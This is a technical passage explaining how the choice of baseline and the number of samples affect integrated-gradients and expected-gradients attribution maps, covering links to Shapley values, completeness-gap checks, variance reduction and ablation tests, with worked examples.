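The formula shows that noise and training images explain different totals, but it doesn't show that training images represent missing pixels better. With either baseline, the attributions add up to the output minus the network's average output on the baseline images. The difference from the average output on photographs is easier to interpret, because the network learned from photographs and its response to noise is an accidental by-product of training.

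### The link to Shapley values

In machine learning, the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features one at a time, is called Baseline Shapley. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also defines Random Baseline Shapley, which draws the baseline from a distribution and averages the results. EG likewise averages IG over baselines drawn from a distribution. SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, usually fills in absent features from a sample of the training data called the background set.

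According to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), IG and Baseline Shapley give the same scores if the function is a sum of smooth one-feature functions, or a sum of products in which no feature appears twice. The running example and $x_1 x_2$ each have one of these forms, so all their EG scores above are also Random Baseline Shapley values.

Neural networks generally don't qualify, and the two methods can give very different results on them. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, study a family of methods that includes both. These methods switch pixels from baseline to input in random groups and run IG on each group in turn. Putting all the pixels in one group gives IG, and putting each pixel in its own group gives Baseline Shapley.

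They tested it on a small network trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, and estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders. With eight or more groups, the maps almost matched the Shapley values. With a single group, which is IG, the error stayed above 1.1, so IG was further from the Shapley values than a map of zeros, which has an error of 1.

The reason to use IG anyway is that it takes less computation. On ResNet-50, switching the pixel values one at a time in a single random order took 696 seconds, while switching them in eight groups took 0.23 seconds. These tests compare IG with Shapley values for a fixed baseline. Averaging over baselines, as EG does, may narrow the gap but is not guaranteed to. Mei and Lin (2026) likewise warn in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* that EG is not in general equal to the exact Shapley value.

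*A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) attributes the gap between integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values to IG's straight-line path, which is more direct than the path the Shapley calculation takes. It constructs a set of baselines that brings IG closer to the Shapley values.

### Missing pixels with known neighbours

EG and Random Baseline Shapley both choose the baseline independently of the input. If one pixel of a goldfinch's wing were missing, we could guess from its neighbours that it was yellow. EG instead compares the pixel with those at the same position in random training images. Using training images as baselines therefore represents knowing nothing about the picture, rather than missing one pixel of it.

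The alternative is a conditional baseline, which fills in the missing features with values that fit the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. But conditional baselines can give credit to an input the model ignores. Let $f = 3x_2$, and let $x_3$ be an exact copy of $x_2$ in the data. Knowing $x_3$ is then as good as knowing $x_2$, so conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* has a similar example, in which an unused feature scores as high as one the model uses.

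*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends choosing a baseline by purpose. Baselines that ignore the input are "true to the model" and suit explaining the model, while baselines conditioned on the input are "true to the data" and suit exploring relationships in the data. By that standard, expected gradients is right to ignore the input when the aim is to explain a network. But then training images can't be justified as showing what a missing pixel would probably have looked like.

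Conditional baselines are also hard to produce for images. Schut and colleagues suggest approximating them by filling in the missing pixels with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

### Realistic endpoints, unrealistic blends

The network was trained on the baseline images, so its output at the start of each path is meaningful. Most of the path, however, consists of blends of two photographs. Halfway between a goldfinch and a bus, for example, the input shows both superimposed. If the photographs are unrelated and have equal contrast, this midpoint image has only about 71% of that contrast. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that such blends don't belong to the training distribution.

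A fully black baseline is unlike any training image, but most of the path from it to the input consists of darker copies of the input photograph. These look more natural than two photographs merged together, such as a goldfinch and a bus. Uniform noise is unrealistic both as a baseline and when blended with the input. Its neighbouring pixels differ by a third of the brightness range on average, far more than in most photographs, and much of that noise remains in the blends.

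Realistic baselines do not guarantee realistic blends of baseline and input, as work on other kinds of data shows. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a version of SHAP for software that flags attacks in network traffic. One variant builds explicit mixtures of two traffic records, and the method repairs any mixture that breaks its validity rules. The variants for decision trees and neural networks do not allow such repairs, so in those variants the method controls only the choice of baselines. Mei and Lin, who explain changes in banks' loss forecasts, point out that a blend of two loan portfolios may be economically meaningless.

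### An average over classes

EG compares the output with its average over the baselines. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from 1,000 classes, its average probability for "goldfinch" over the training set is about 0.001. For a confident prediction of "goldfinch", EG therefore attributes almost all of the probability to the input.

With two classes, the average prediction is a less useful reference. Suppose a network gives every tumour slide a probability of 0.95 and every healthy slide 0.05, and half the training slides show tumours. The average is 0.5, so the scores for a tumour slide add up to 0.45. Half the draws compare it with another tumour slide, and the scores from those comparisons sum to zero. The individual scores are generally not zero, so they add differences between tumours to the map.

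*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a method for microscope slides, avoids this by drawing baselines only from the opposite class. To explain a tumour slide, it samples patches from slides without tumours. In the example, this would double the total to 0.90. The paper also rejects the dataset mean because it tends to favour whichever class is most common.

Other fields restrict the background set in a similar way. The intrusion-detection method uses only harmless traffic. Martino and Tschiatschek cite work in particle physics where averaging over background events (the ordinary collisions that researchers try to separate from the rare ones they are looking for) gave more meaningful scores than a zero baseline. All of these methods rely on a class that clearly counts as normal, which ImageNet lacks.

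Two baselines can also give nearly the same total attribution but different maps. Schut and colleagues used IG to explain ResNet-50's prediction for a photograph of a toucan, with black, white, mean-colour, uniform-noise and blurred baselines. ResNet-50 gave all five baselines a "toucan" probability below 0.5%, so the total attributions were almost identical, but the maps looked different.

### Which images to draw

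The choice of background set can even change which feature ranks first. Suppose the running example has two groups of training images, one with pixels $(0.2, 0.6)$ and the other with pixels $(0.8, 0.2)$. For the input $(0.8, 0.6)$:

| Background set | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group with pixels (0.2, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Group with pixels (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 1.20 |
| Both groups equally | 0.30 | 0.60 |

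All three rows are exact. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that, in general, changing the background distribution changes the target scores. Drawing more images from one distribution brings the estimate closer to its target but doesn't show which distribution to use.

By contrast, *RelShap* (2026) describes the effect of the choice of reference data as negligible. But it means the choice between the training set and the full dataset, which should look much alike, and it makes an exception for large distribution shifts. It cites earlier work in which manipulating the background data could badly distort SHAP explanations. The tumour and traffic examples fall under the exception because they change the distribution on purpose.

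Even after the distribution is chosen, a small random sample from it can change which features rank highest, as Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. They instead use kernel thinning, which picks a small subset of the data whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full set. It often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many images, while picking the centres of clusters often gave larger errors. They also prove that the worst-case error in a model's average output, which SHAP-style scores rely on, shrinks as the subset's distribution gets closer to the full one.

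EG gives every baseline the same weight. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives more weight to baselines whose attribution maps pick out influential pixels.

### Baselines that resemble the input

Comparing a tumour with healthy tissue makes the baselines as different as possible from the input in the respect that matters. Some methods instead look for baselines similar to the input. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) describes choosing background records by their similarity to the unusual reading, which made the SHAP values vary less than with a random background set. Lower variability is weak evidence of a better explanation, because using the input itself as the baseline would remove all variability and make every score zero.

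Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, make the most developed case for baselines similar to the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and they would draw baselines from the same linear piece as the input. In their example, the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$ but 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. They call the first result misleading because both points lie in the piece where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$.

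IG's attribution is defensible, though. Most of the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1.5, 1.5)$ lies in the piece where $x_2$ has the larger weight, so $x_2$ did contribute more of the rise. If every baseline lay in the same piece as the input, the gradient would be constant, and expected gradients would multiply the gradient at the input by the input's difference from the average baseline, which would bring back the saturation problem.

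Local Path Integration groups the training images by the network's outputs, into 9 neighbourhoods for VGG-16 and 7 for ResNet-34, and draws baselines from the neighbourhood that contains the input. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, a neighbourhood covers more than 100 classes on average, so the paths must still cross many linear pieces. The method is better understood as expected gradients with a background set of images that give similar network outputs.

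This may also help with a flaw that Yang and colleagues see in EG maps, which often give too much importance to the background. A random training image usually differs from the input in the background as much as in the object, so EG multiplies the gradients of background pixels by large differences. Images with similar outputs are more likely to share a background, such as the sky behind two birds. Local Path Integration scored slightly better than EG in ablation tests on both networks.

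*Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions* (Payne, Patrick and Fernandez) keeps the random training images but uses only points within a fixed distance of the input. It averages the gradients at those points without multiplying by the difference from the baseline, so the scores no longer satisfy completeness. At a very small radius, the result is close to the plain gradient. The paper's maps for the same image changed noticeably between radii of 1, 500 and 2,000, so the radius is another setting to choose, like the blur width or noise level.

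## How many samples each baseline needs

The number of samples a map needs depends on the kind of baseline. With a single baseline, the error comes from replacing an integral with a sum, and its size depends on how sharply the gradient changes along the path. With a distribution of baselines, the error is random and falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

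### Adding up gradients along one path

The simplest rule divides the path into $m$ equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each step. In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.6)$ with a black baseline, the gradient for $x_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 1.6. The gradient is highest at the end of each step, so the rule overestimates the score by $0.64/m$. The exact score is 0.64, and the rule gives 0.704 with 10 steps and 0.653 with 50. The score of $x_2$ is exact with one step because its gradient is constant.

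Taking the gradient in the middle of each step removes this error when the gradient changes steadily, and shrinks it a great deal when the gradient curves. For the saturating function $1 - e^{-5x}$ with baseline 0 and input 1, both rules underestimate the score by these amounts:

| Steps | Gradient at the end of each step | Gradient in the middle of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.26% |
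| 50 | 4.9% | 0.04% |

Doubling the steps roughly halves the first error and quarters the second. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that the completeness gap roughly halved with each doubling for a variant of IG on artificial data.

Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, give a bound for the end-of-step rule. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error in the sum of the scores is at most

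$$\frac{L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2m}.$$

Doubling the distance to the baseline quadruples the error bound, so distant baselines such as the maximum-distance baseline tend to need more steps. The bound doesn't depend on whether the path stays close to the training data.

More accurate integration rules help less when the gradient jumps, as it does in a ReLU network. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with baseline 0 and input 3, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 a third of the way along the path. The correct attribution is 1, and the midpoint rule gives 0.9 with 10 steps and 0.99 with 100. The error again falls only as $1/m$.

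Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, avoid the problem by building graph networks whose output is a polynomial in the input. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses the positions and weights of $m$ points, integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. The gradient of their four-block network has degree 15 at most, so 8 samples gave the exact integral up to rounding error. This guarantee doesn't extend to networks with ReLU or softmax. Ordinary IG with 50 steps did almost as well as the exact method in ablation tests on the polynomial networks, so its summation error hardly mattered there.

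### The completeness gap as a test

The completeness gap shows whether the number of steps is large enough. With $g(\alpha)$ as the model's output along the path, as in the proof of completeness, the computed scores add up to

$$\sum_i \hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\right),$$

which is the same $m$-step rule applied to the slope of the output. The exact integral of that slope is $f(x) - f(x')$. As Feng and colleagues prove, the completeness gap is therefore exactly the summation error of the total, and checking it takes only the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

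The inventors of IG advised adding samples until the gap is at most 5% of the output difference, according to *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024). Swain and Singhi measured the gap on about 40,000 ImageNet images that Inception V3 classified correctly. It averaged 71% with 16 samples, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128, which is still slightly above the 5% standard.

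Other networks need far fewer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the change in output among routes through the network instead of among pixels. With a black baseline and 1,012 images of the digit 3, the gap was below 1% with 8 steps. For most images, the top-ranked routes at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps.

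The gap also differs between inputs to the same network. In a test with 6,941 features, *Causal Integrated Gradients* found a median gap of 0.0033 for ordinary IG, but the largest gap was about 200,000 times the smallest. *GNN-VIEW* found that the gap still varied a lot between its weather-model maps at 4 steps. It makes sense to check the gap for every map instead of choosing one number of steps for a whole model. Google Cloud recommends starting with 50 steps and adding more until the gap is acceptable.

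The gap can be small even when the scores are wrong, because errors in different features can cancel. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at $(0.8, 0.8)$ with a black baseline, using the gradient at the end of each of 10 steps gives scores of 0.704 and −0.704. The correct scores are 0.64 and −0.64, yet the gap is zero. Swain and Singhi point out that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error across features. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the two maps would reveal the error, since the scores change to 0.672 and −0.672.

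The gap also doesn't show whether the baseline is the one the user meant. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, used EG and IG to explain how unsure a language model is about an answer to a question. In one comparison, adding a test result to the prompt reduced the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To use the prompt without the result as a baseline, they had to align its words with those of the longer prompt, which changed the model's response to it. With the aligned baseline, the same comparison showed an increase of 0.003. IG accounted for that increase with a gap of only about 0.00001, although they had wanted to explain the original reduction. They recommend evaluating the baseline before and after any such preparation.

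If the gap stops shrinking as the number of steps grows, something other than summation is causing it. *GRALIS* (2026), which describes a related attribution method, divides that method's error into numerical error, which more computing reduces, and structural error, which is built into the method. Its observed gap of about 0.40 was partly structural. Exact IG has no structural error, so a persistent gap suggests a mistake, such as attributing one output and comparing the sum with a different output.

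### Placing the steps unevenly

Evenly spaced steps waste samples where the gradient hardly changes. Swain and Singhi found that, on a path from black, Inception V3's gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way along, where the image becomes bright enough to recognise. With 16 evenly spaced samples, only one or two fall in the first tenth.

They therefore measured how fast the gradient changes on 200 images, chose the positions that minimise a bound on the error, and used those positions for every other image. The table shows the average completeness gap, as a share of the output difference.

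| Method | 16 samples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| IG, chosen steps | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG, even steps | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| Blur IG, chosen steps | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |

Choosing where to sample along the path, instead of spacing samples evenly, helps ordinary integrated gradients (IG) a lot at 16 samples but no longer helps at 128. It helps Blur IG more, because the blurred images become recognisable only near the end of the path. For Blur IG, 16 chosen samples do as well as 64 evenly spaced ones.

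Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, choose the steps separately for each image. They split the path into a few equal intervals, compute the model's probability for the label at each boundary, and give each interval steps in proportion to the square root of the change in probability across it. Making steps proportional to the change itself left almost none for the flat intervals. On Inception V3, their method needed 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing to reach a gap of 0.02, and 3.6 times fewer to reach 0.005. The extra evaluations added at most 3.2% to the running time. Using more than eight intervals made the gap worse, because some intervals again got too few steps.

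These savings apply to the sum of the pixel scores, since Bhat and Raychowdhury place steps where the output changes and measure the gap in the output. A pixel's gradient can change sharply where the output is flat, if other pixels' gradients change in the opposite direction. The method may therefore save fewer steps when the aim is accurate scores for individual pixels.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, found that uneven steps made little difference to ordinary IG but helped much more with the paper's new method. That method multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output, so nearly all of the result comes from a short stretch of the path. With it, 50 uneven steps produced maps as good as 600 even ones. However, its scores sum to the integral of the squared slope instead of the change in output, so you can't use the completeness gap to check them.

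For IG, Niwarthana and colleagues note that changing how samples are spaced along the same path affects the numerical error but not the exact answer. This holds only if each gradient is weighted by the length of path it represents, because a plain average of unevenly spaced gradients estimates a different quantity.

### Many baselines or many steps

EG has two sources of random error, because each sample draws a baseline and a position on the path. Let $s_i$ be one sample's contribution to the score of feature $i$. Its variance splits into two parts:

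$$\mathrm{Var}(s_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{x'}\big[\phi_i^{IG}(x, x')\big]}_{V_B,\ \text{between baselines}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(s_i \mid x')\big]}_{V_P,\ \text{along the path}} .$$

Suppose $V_B = 1$, $V_P = 4$ and the budget is 500 samples. If we draw 10 baselines and compute a full IG map for each with 50 steps, the variance of the average is $1/10 = 0.1$, assuming the summation error is negligible. If we instead draw 500 baselines and take one random position for each, the variance is $(1 + 4)/500 = 0.01$, even though most of the variation here is along the path. Full IG maps would need 100 baselines, or 5,000 samples, to match this.

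In general, single draws beat full maps of $m$ steps whenever $V_P$ is less than $m - 1$ times $V_B$. With 50 steps, full maps are better only if the variation along the path is more than 49 times the variation between baselines. This can happen when all the baselines give nearly the same map. With only one baseline, evenly spaced steps are the right choice.

For $x_1$ in the running example with uniform noise, the exact score is 0.307, with $V_B = 0.089$ and $V_P = 0.022$. Ten baselines with 50 steps each estimate the score with a standard error of 0.094, while 500 single draws have a standard error of 0.015. Dividing the path into 500 equal slices and placing one draw in each, in random order, reduces the variance by another 9% without extra gradient evaluations.

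A small set of baselines also limits accuracy, however many steps each one gets. Achara and colleagues computed full IG paths from 128 reference prompts. Most needed 512 steps and five needed 2,048, for a total of 73,216 samples to explain one prompt. The scores were accurate for those 128 prompts, but as an estimate for the whole training set, their average would still have a variance of $V_B/128$.

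### Why completeness is not enough for expected gradients

Sturmfels and colleagues used completeness to monitor the convergence of both IG and EG, and found that EG converged more slowly with the same number of samples. But the gap between the sum of the scores and the total that completeness requires can be zero long before the individual scores are right.

For the linear model $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.6)$, with uniform noise as the baseline distribution, the exact EG scores are $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ and $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. If we take a single sample and draw the baseline $(0.2, 0.7)$, the scores are 1.2 and −0.3. They sum to 0.9, which is exactly the output at the input, 3.4, minus the output at the drawn baseline, 2.5. The gap is therefore zero, even though the first score is twice its correct value and the second has the wrong sign.

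This is true of every draw in a linear model, because the gradient is constant and there is no error along the path. In a nonlinear model, comparing the sum with the outputs of the drawn baselines detects error along the path but not the error from drawing an unrepresentative set of baselines, which is often larger.

Comparing the sum with the average output over the whole distribution is a stricter test, but it still checks only the total. In the example above, the average output over uniform noise is also 2.5, so this gap is zero too.

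In four artificial test cases, Achara and colleagues found that the ranking of the words settled before their scores did. With training prompts as baselines, the median rank correlation between runs with different numbers of samples was 0.995. But the scores differed by 16% in relative distance, above their limit of 10%, and the median gap was 0.065, above the limit of 0.01. A map's scores may therefore be unreliable even when its ranking looks stable.

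### Standard errors and repeated runs

A more direct check is the standard error of each feature's score. If $s_i^{(1)}, \dots, s_i^{(k)}$ are the contributions of the $k$ samples, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(s_i^{(j)} - \hat\phi_i\big)^2}.$$

Estimating the standard error of each pixel's score needs no extra gradients, only a running sum of the squared contributions. The software can then show which scores are large relative to their standard errors. A cut-off of two standard errors is too lenient for a whole image, because about 4,000 pixels of a 299 × 299 grey image would pass it by chance even if every true score were zero. The estimated standard error can also be too low if the sample misses a few rare draws with very large gradients.

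Alternatively, we can compute two maps with separate random draws, measure their correlation $r$, and use their average as the final map so that no samples are wasted. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the average should have a correlation of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ with the exact map. This is 0.82 when $r = 0.5$ and 0.94 when $r = 0.8$.

The runs must draw their baselines separately. Two runs that use the same 100 training images have the same error from choosing those images, so they will agree more closely than independent runs would. Achara and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in one of their checks, which compared averages that reused many of the same calculations.

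Plotting absolute values makes sampling error look like importance. If a pixel's true score is zero, its estimated score is randomly positive or negative, but the absolute value averages about 0.8 standard errors. A map made with too few samples therefore shows a haze of unimportant pixels. Averaging several maps reduces the haze only if the absolute values are taken after averaging, as Achara and colleagues did.

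### Noise around the input

The Gaussian baseline needs more samples as the noise gets smaller, because its score shrinks faster than the sampling error. To see how many, expand the gradient in one sample's contribution, with $g_i$ as the gradient at the input and $H_{ij}$ as the second derivatives:

$$-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f(x + t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i} \approx -\varepsilon_i\, g_i \;-\; t\,\varepsilon_i \sum_j H_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j .$$

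The first term averages to zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma_n |g_i|$. The second contains the score, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_n^2 H_{ii}$. After $k$ samples, the error from the first term relative to the score is

$$\frac{\sigma_n |g_i| / \sqrt{k}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_n^2 |H_{ii}|} = \frac{2\,|g_i|}{\sqrt{k}\,\sigma_n\,|H_{ii}|}.$$

To keep this ratio fixed, $k$ must grow in proportion to $1/\sigma_n^2$. In the running example, estimating the score of $x_1$ to within 10% takes about 6,700 samples at $\sigma_n = 0.2$ and 26,000 at $\sigma_n = 0.1$. The true score of $x_2$ is zero, but with 500 samples at $\sigma_n = 0.1$ its estimate has a standard error of 0.013, which is larger than the magnitude of the true score of $x_1$, 0.01.

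Pairing each noise draw with its negative fixes this. If both members of the pair use the same $t$, the average of their contributions is

$$-\frac{\varepsilon_i}{2}\left[\frac{\partial f(x + t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f(x - t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] \approx -t\,\varepsilon_i \sum_j H_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j .$$

The $g_i$ term has cancelled. The mean and standard deviation of what remains both scale as $\sigma_n^2$, so, to leading order, the relative error no longer depends on the noise level. In the running example, 300 pairs (600 samples) are enough for 10% accuracy at any $\sigma_n$, and every pair gives $x_2$ exactly zero.

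Statisticians call this antithetic sampling. The lecture notes *SHAP Computation* explain it for Shapley values with the identity $\mathrm{Var}(Z_1 + Z_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Z_1) + \mathrm{Var}(Z_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_1, Z_2)$, where a negative covariance reduces the variance of the sum. The notes also describe giving more samples to features whose contributions vary more. That doesn't help EG within one image, because each gradient evaluation covers every pixel, but the same approach could give more samples to the images with the largest standard errors.

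Pairing doesn't remove the error from interactions between pixels. The terms $H_{ij}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ for different pixels average to zero but add variance. If a pixel's interaction with each of 1,000 others were as strong as its own curvature, 10% accuracy would take about 130,000 pairs. The expansion also assumes a smooth function. In a ReLU network, a pair that stays within one linear piece correctly contributes zero, so the whole score comes from pairs that cross a boundary between pieces. Limiting the noise to the valid pixel range weakens the cancellation, because the noise in the two members of a pair may no longer be equal and opposite.

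Uniform noise images can be paired in a similar way, each with its negative, so that a baseline pixel of 0.3 is followed by one of 0.7. For $x_2$ in the running example, the scores from every pair average to exactly 0.3, the correct score. Training images can't be paired this way, because the negative of a photograph does not look like a photograph.

### What the running example costs

The table gives the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of the score. For the black baseline, it gives the number of end-of-step samples needed to reduce the error itself to 10%. The training pixels follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2.

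| Baseline | Samples for $x_1$ | Samples for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 1 |
| Training images | 45 | 400 |
| Uniform noise | 120 | 830 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma_n = 0.1$, separate draws | 26,000 | never, since the score is 0 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma_n = 0.1$, paired draws | 600 | 2, exactly 0 |

With random baselines, $x_2$ needs more samples than $x_1$ because its score varies more between baselines relative to its size. Uniform noise needs more samples than training images because its pixel values are more spread out. Real networks would need different numbers of samples because their gradients change much more along the path and between baselines.

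### Numbers in use

Published work and software differ widely in how many samples they use:

| Source | Method | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original IG paper | IG | 20 to 300 |
| Captum | IG | 50 by default |
| Sturmfels and colleagues | IG and EG, all baselines | 500 |
| Erion and colleagues | EG during training | 1 per input per step |
| Achara and colleagues, SmolLM3 | EG | 512 |
| Achara and colleagues, Llama 2 | EG | 3 sets of 1,024 |
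| Captum | EG | 5 by default |
| SHAP | EG | 200 by default |

Achara and colleagues arrived at 3,072 samples for Llama 2 by trial and error. They first used one set of 1,024 training prompts and 1,024 samples, but the ranking of the words failed their stability checks. The average of three separate sets passed. However, 3,072 samples were enough only by the limits they had chosen for 20 questions, and the checks didn't test the accuracy of individual scores.

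Captum is Meta's library for explaining PyTorch models. Its *Integrated Gradients* function uses the Gauss–Legendre rule and returns the completeness gap only if the user asks for it. Its EG function, GradientShap, takes five samples by default, which is far too few for a single map. In the running example with uniform noise, five samples would give $x_2$ a score with the wrong sign 22% of the time.

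The 200 samples that the SHAP library uses would give the right sign almost every time, with a standard error of about 20% of the score. The library's function also accepts a random seed, so a user can compare two separate runs by calling it again with a different seed.

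## How the choice of baseline changes ablation scores

An ablation test checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest matter to the network. It replaces those pixels with other values, called the fill, and measures how far the output falls. The fill can differ from the baseline. For example, one can compute a map with a black baseline and then test it by blurring the top pixels. But both represent missing pixels, and a map tends to score better when they match.

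### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test starts with the original image, replaces its pixels from the highest-ranked down, and plots the output after each step. A good map makes the output fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with an image made only of replacement values and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the usual convention of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number, which Kim and colleagues call DiffID.

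The two-pixel example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.6)$, shows how much ablation scores depend on the fill. The output starts at 2.44. For a given fill, both orders of deletion end at the same value, so the test only compares how much each pixel lowers the output when deleted first.

| Fill | Output after replacing $x_1$ | Output after replacing $x_2$ | Pixel a good map ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
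| Black (0) | 1.80 | 0.64 | $x_2$ |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 2.05 | 2.14 | $x_1$ |
| Blurred copy (0.7) | 2.29 | 2.74 | $x_1$ |

IG with a black baseline gives scores of 0.64 and 1.8, so it ranks $x_2$ first, which passes the test with the black fill and fails with the blurred and mid-grey fills. IG with a blurred baseline gives 0.15 and −0.3, so it passes with the blurred and mid-grey fills and fails with the black one. The network and the input are the same in every row.

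This function adds up separate effects of single features. For any such function, IG ranks the pixels in the best possible order if ablated pixels are filled with their baseline values.

### The Distill tests

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues ran two kinds of ablation test on Inception V4, using 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. They computed a map for every image with each baseline, using 500 samples, $\sigma_b = 20$ and $\sigma_n = 1$. As a control, they ranked the pixels at random.

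The top-k test replaced a growing share of the highest-ranked pixels, either with the mean or with the matching pixels of a blurred copy. The curves show the network's logit (its score before the softmax) for the correct label as a fraction of the original logit. Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines on these tests. The blurred baseline matched them when the replacement pixels were also blurred.

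That last result is hard to interpret because the blurred baseline and the blurred fill both used $\sigma_b = 20$. They were the same image, so the test replaced pixels with the values that IG had compared them with. A fill with a different blur width would have been a more independent check. Sturmfels and colleagues recognized the general problem and asked whether a uniform noise baseline would do better with a uniform noise fill, and whether training images would do better as baselines with a fill from another photograph. They left both experiments to future work.

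Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so they can reveal the value of a deleted pixel. In the second kind of test, Sturmfels and colleagues therefore replaced a whole box of pixels around each map's centre of mass, again with the mean or with blurred pixels. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than the random control.

The paper suggests that this is because the object is usually near the middle of a photograph. The control was a strong one, because the centre of mass of a 299 × 299 map of independent random values almost always lies within a pixel of the middle of the image, so the control amounts to deleting a central box. The centre of mass is also a crude summary of a map. In a photograph with a bird on each side, a perfect map could have its centre of mass on the empty sky between them.

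### Why a fill favours the matching baseline

For a linear model, we can work out exactly which map wins. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and let $r$ be the fill. Replacing a set $T$ of pixels gives the output

$$f(x) - \sum_{i \in T} w_i (x_i - r_i).$$

Suppose the image has $d$ pixels and $\pi_j$ is the pixel that the map ranks in place $j$. The average output over the $d$ steps of the deletion test is

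$$f(x) - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, w_{\pi_j}\big(x_{\pi_j} - r_{\pi_j}\big).$$

The first pixel replaced counts $d$ times in the average because it stays replaced at every later step, while the last counts once. Replacing pixels in descending order of $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the IG score with $r$ as the baseline, therefore gives the lowest average.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove this for a fill of zeros. The best order then ranks features by $w_i x_i$, the gradient times the input. IG with a zero baseline gives this order, as do occlusion, which blanks out one feature at a time, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the outputs. (The paper's formula gives IG only half of its correct value, but this doesn't change the order.) The same order is also best for insertion.

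Their second result concerns a fill that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. This noise is 0.5 on average, so the expected output becomes

$$f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in T} w_i .$$

When a pixel is ablated by adding noise, the average change in a linear model's output depends on the pixel's weight, not its value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best for this fill, because both give $w_i$ in a linear model, but they have the sign wrong. Take $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and noise with a mean of 0.5. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, but adding noise to $x_1$ raises the output by 1.5 on average, while adding it to $x_2$ lowers the output by 1. Deleting pixels in order of their gradients therefore gives the worst deletion score. That order would give the best score if the noise lowered the pixels on average, and every order would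 score the same on average if the noise had a mean of zero.

Their broader point still holds after the correction. The best map depends on the image with a zero fill but only on the weights with added noise, so no single map can be best for both. However, the uniform fill in their experiments replaces pixels with noise, whereas the proof adds noise to them. By the formula above, the best order then ranks pixels by $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, which is EG with uniform noise as the baseline.

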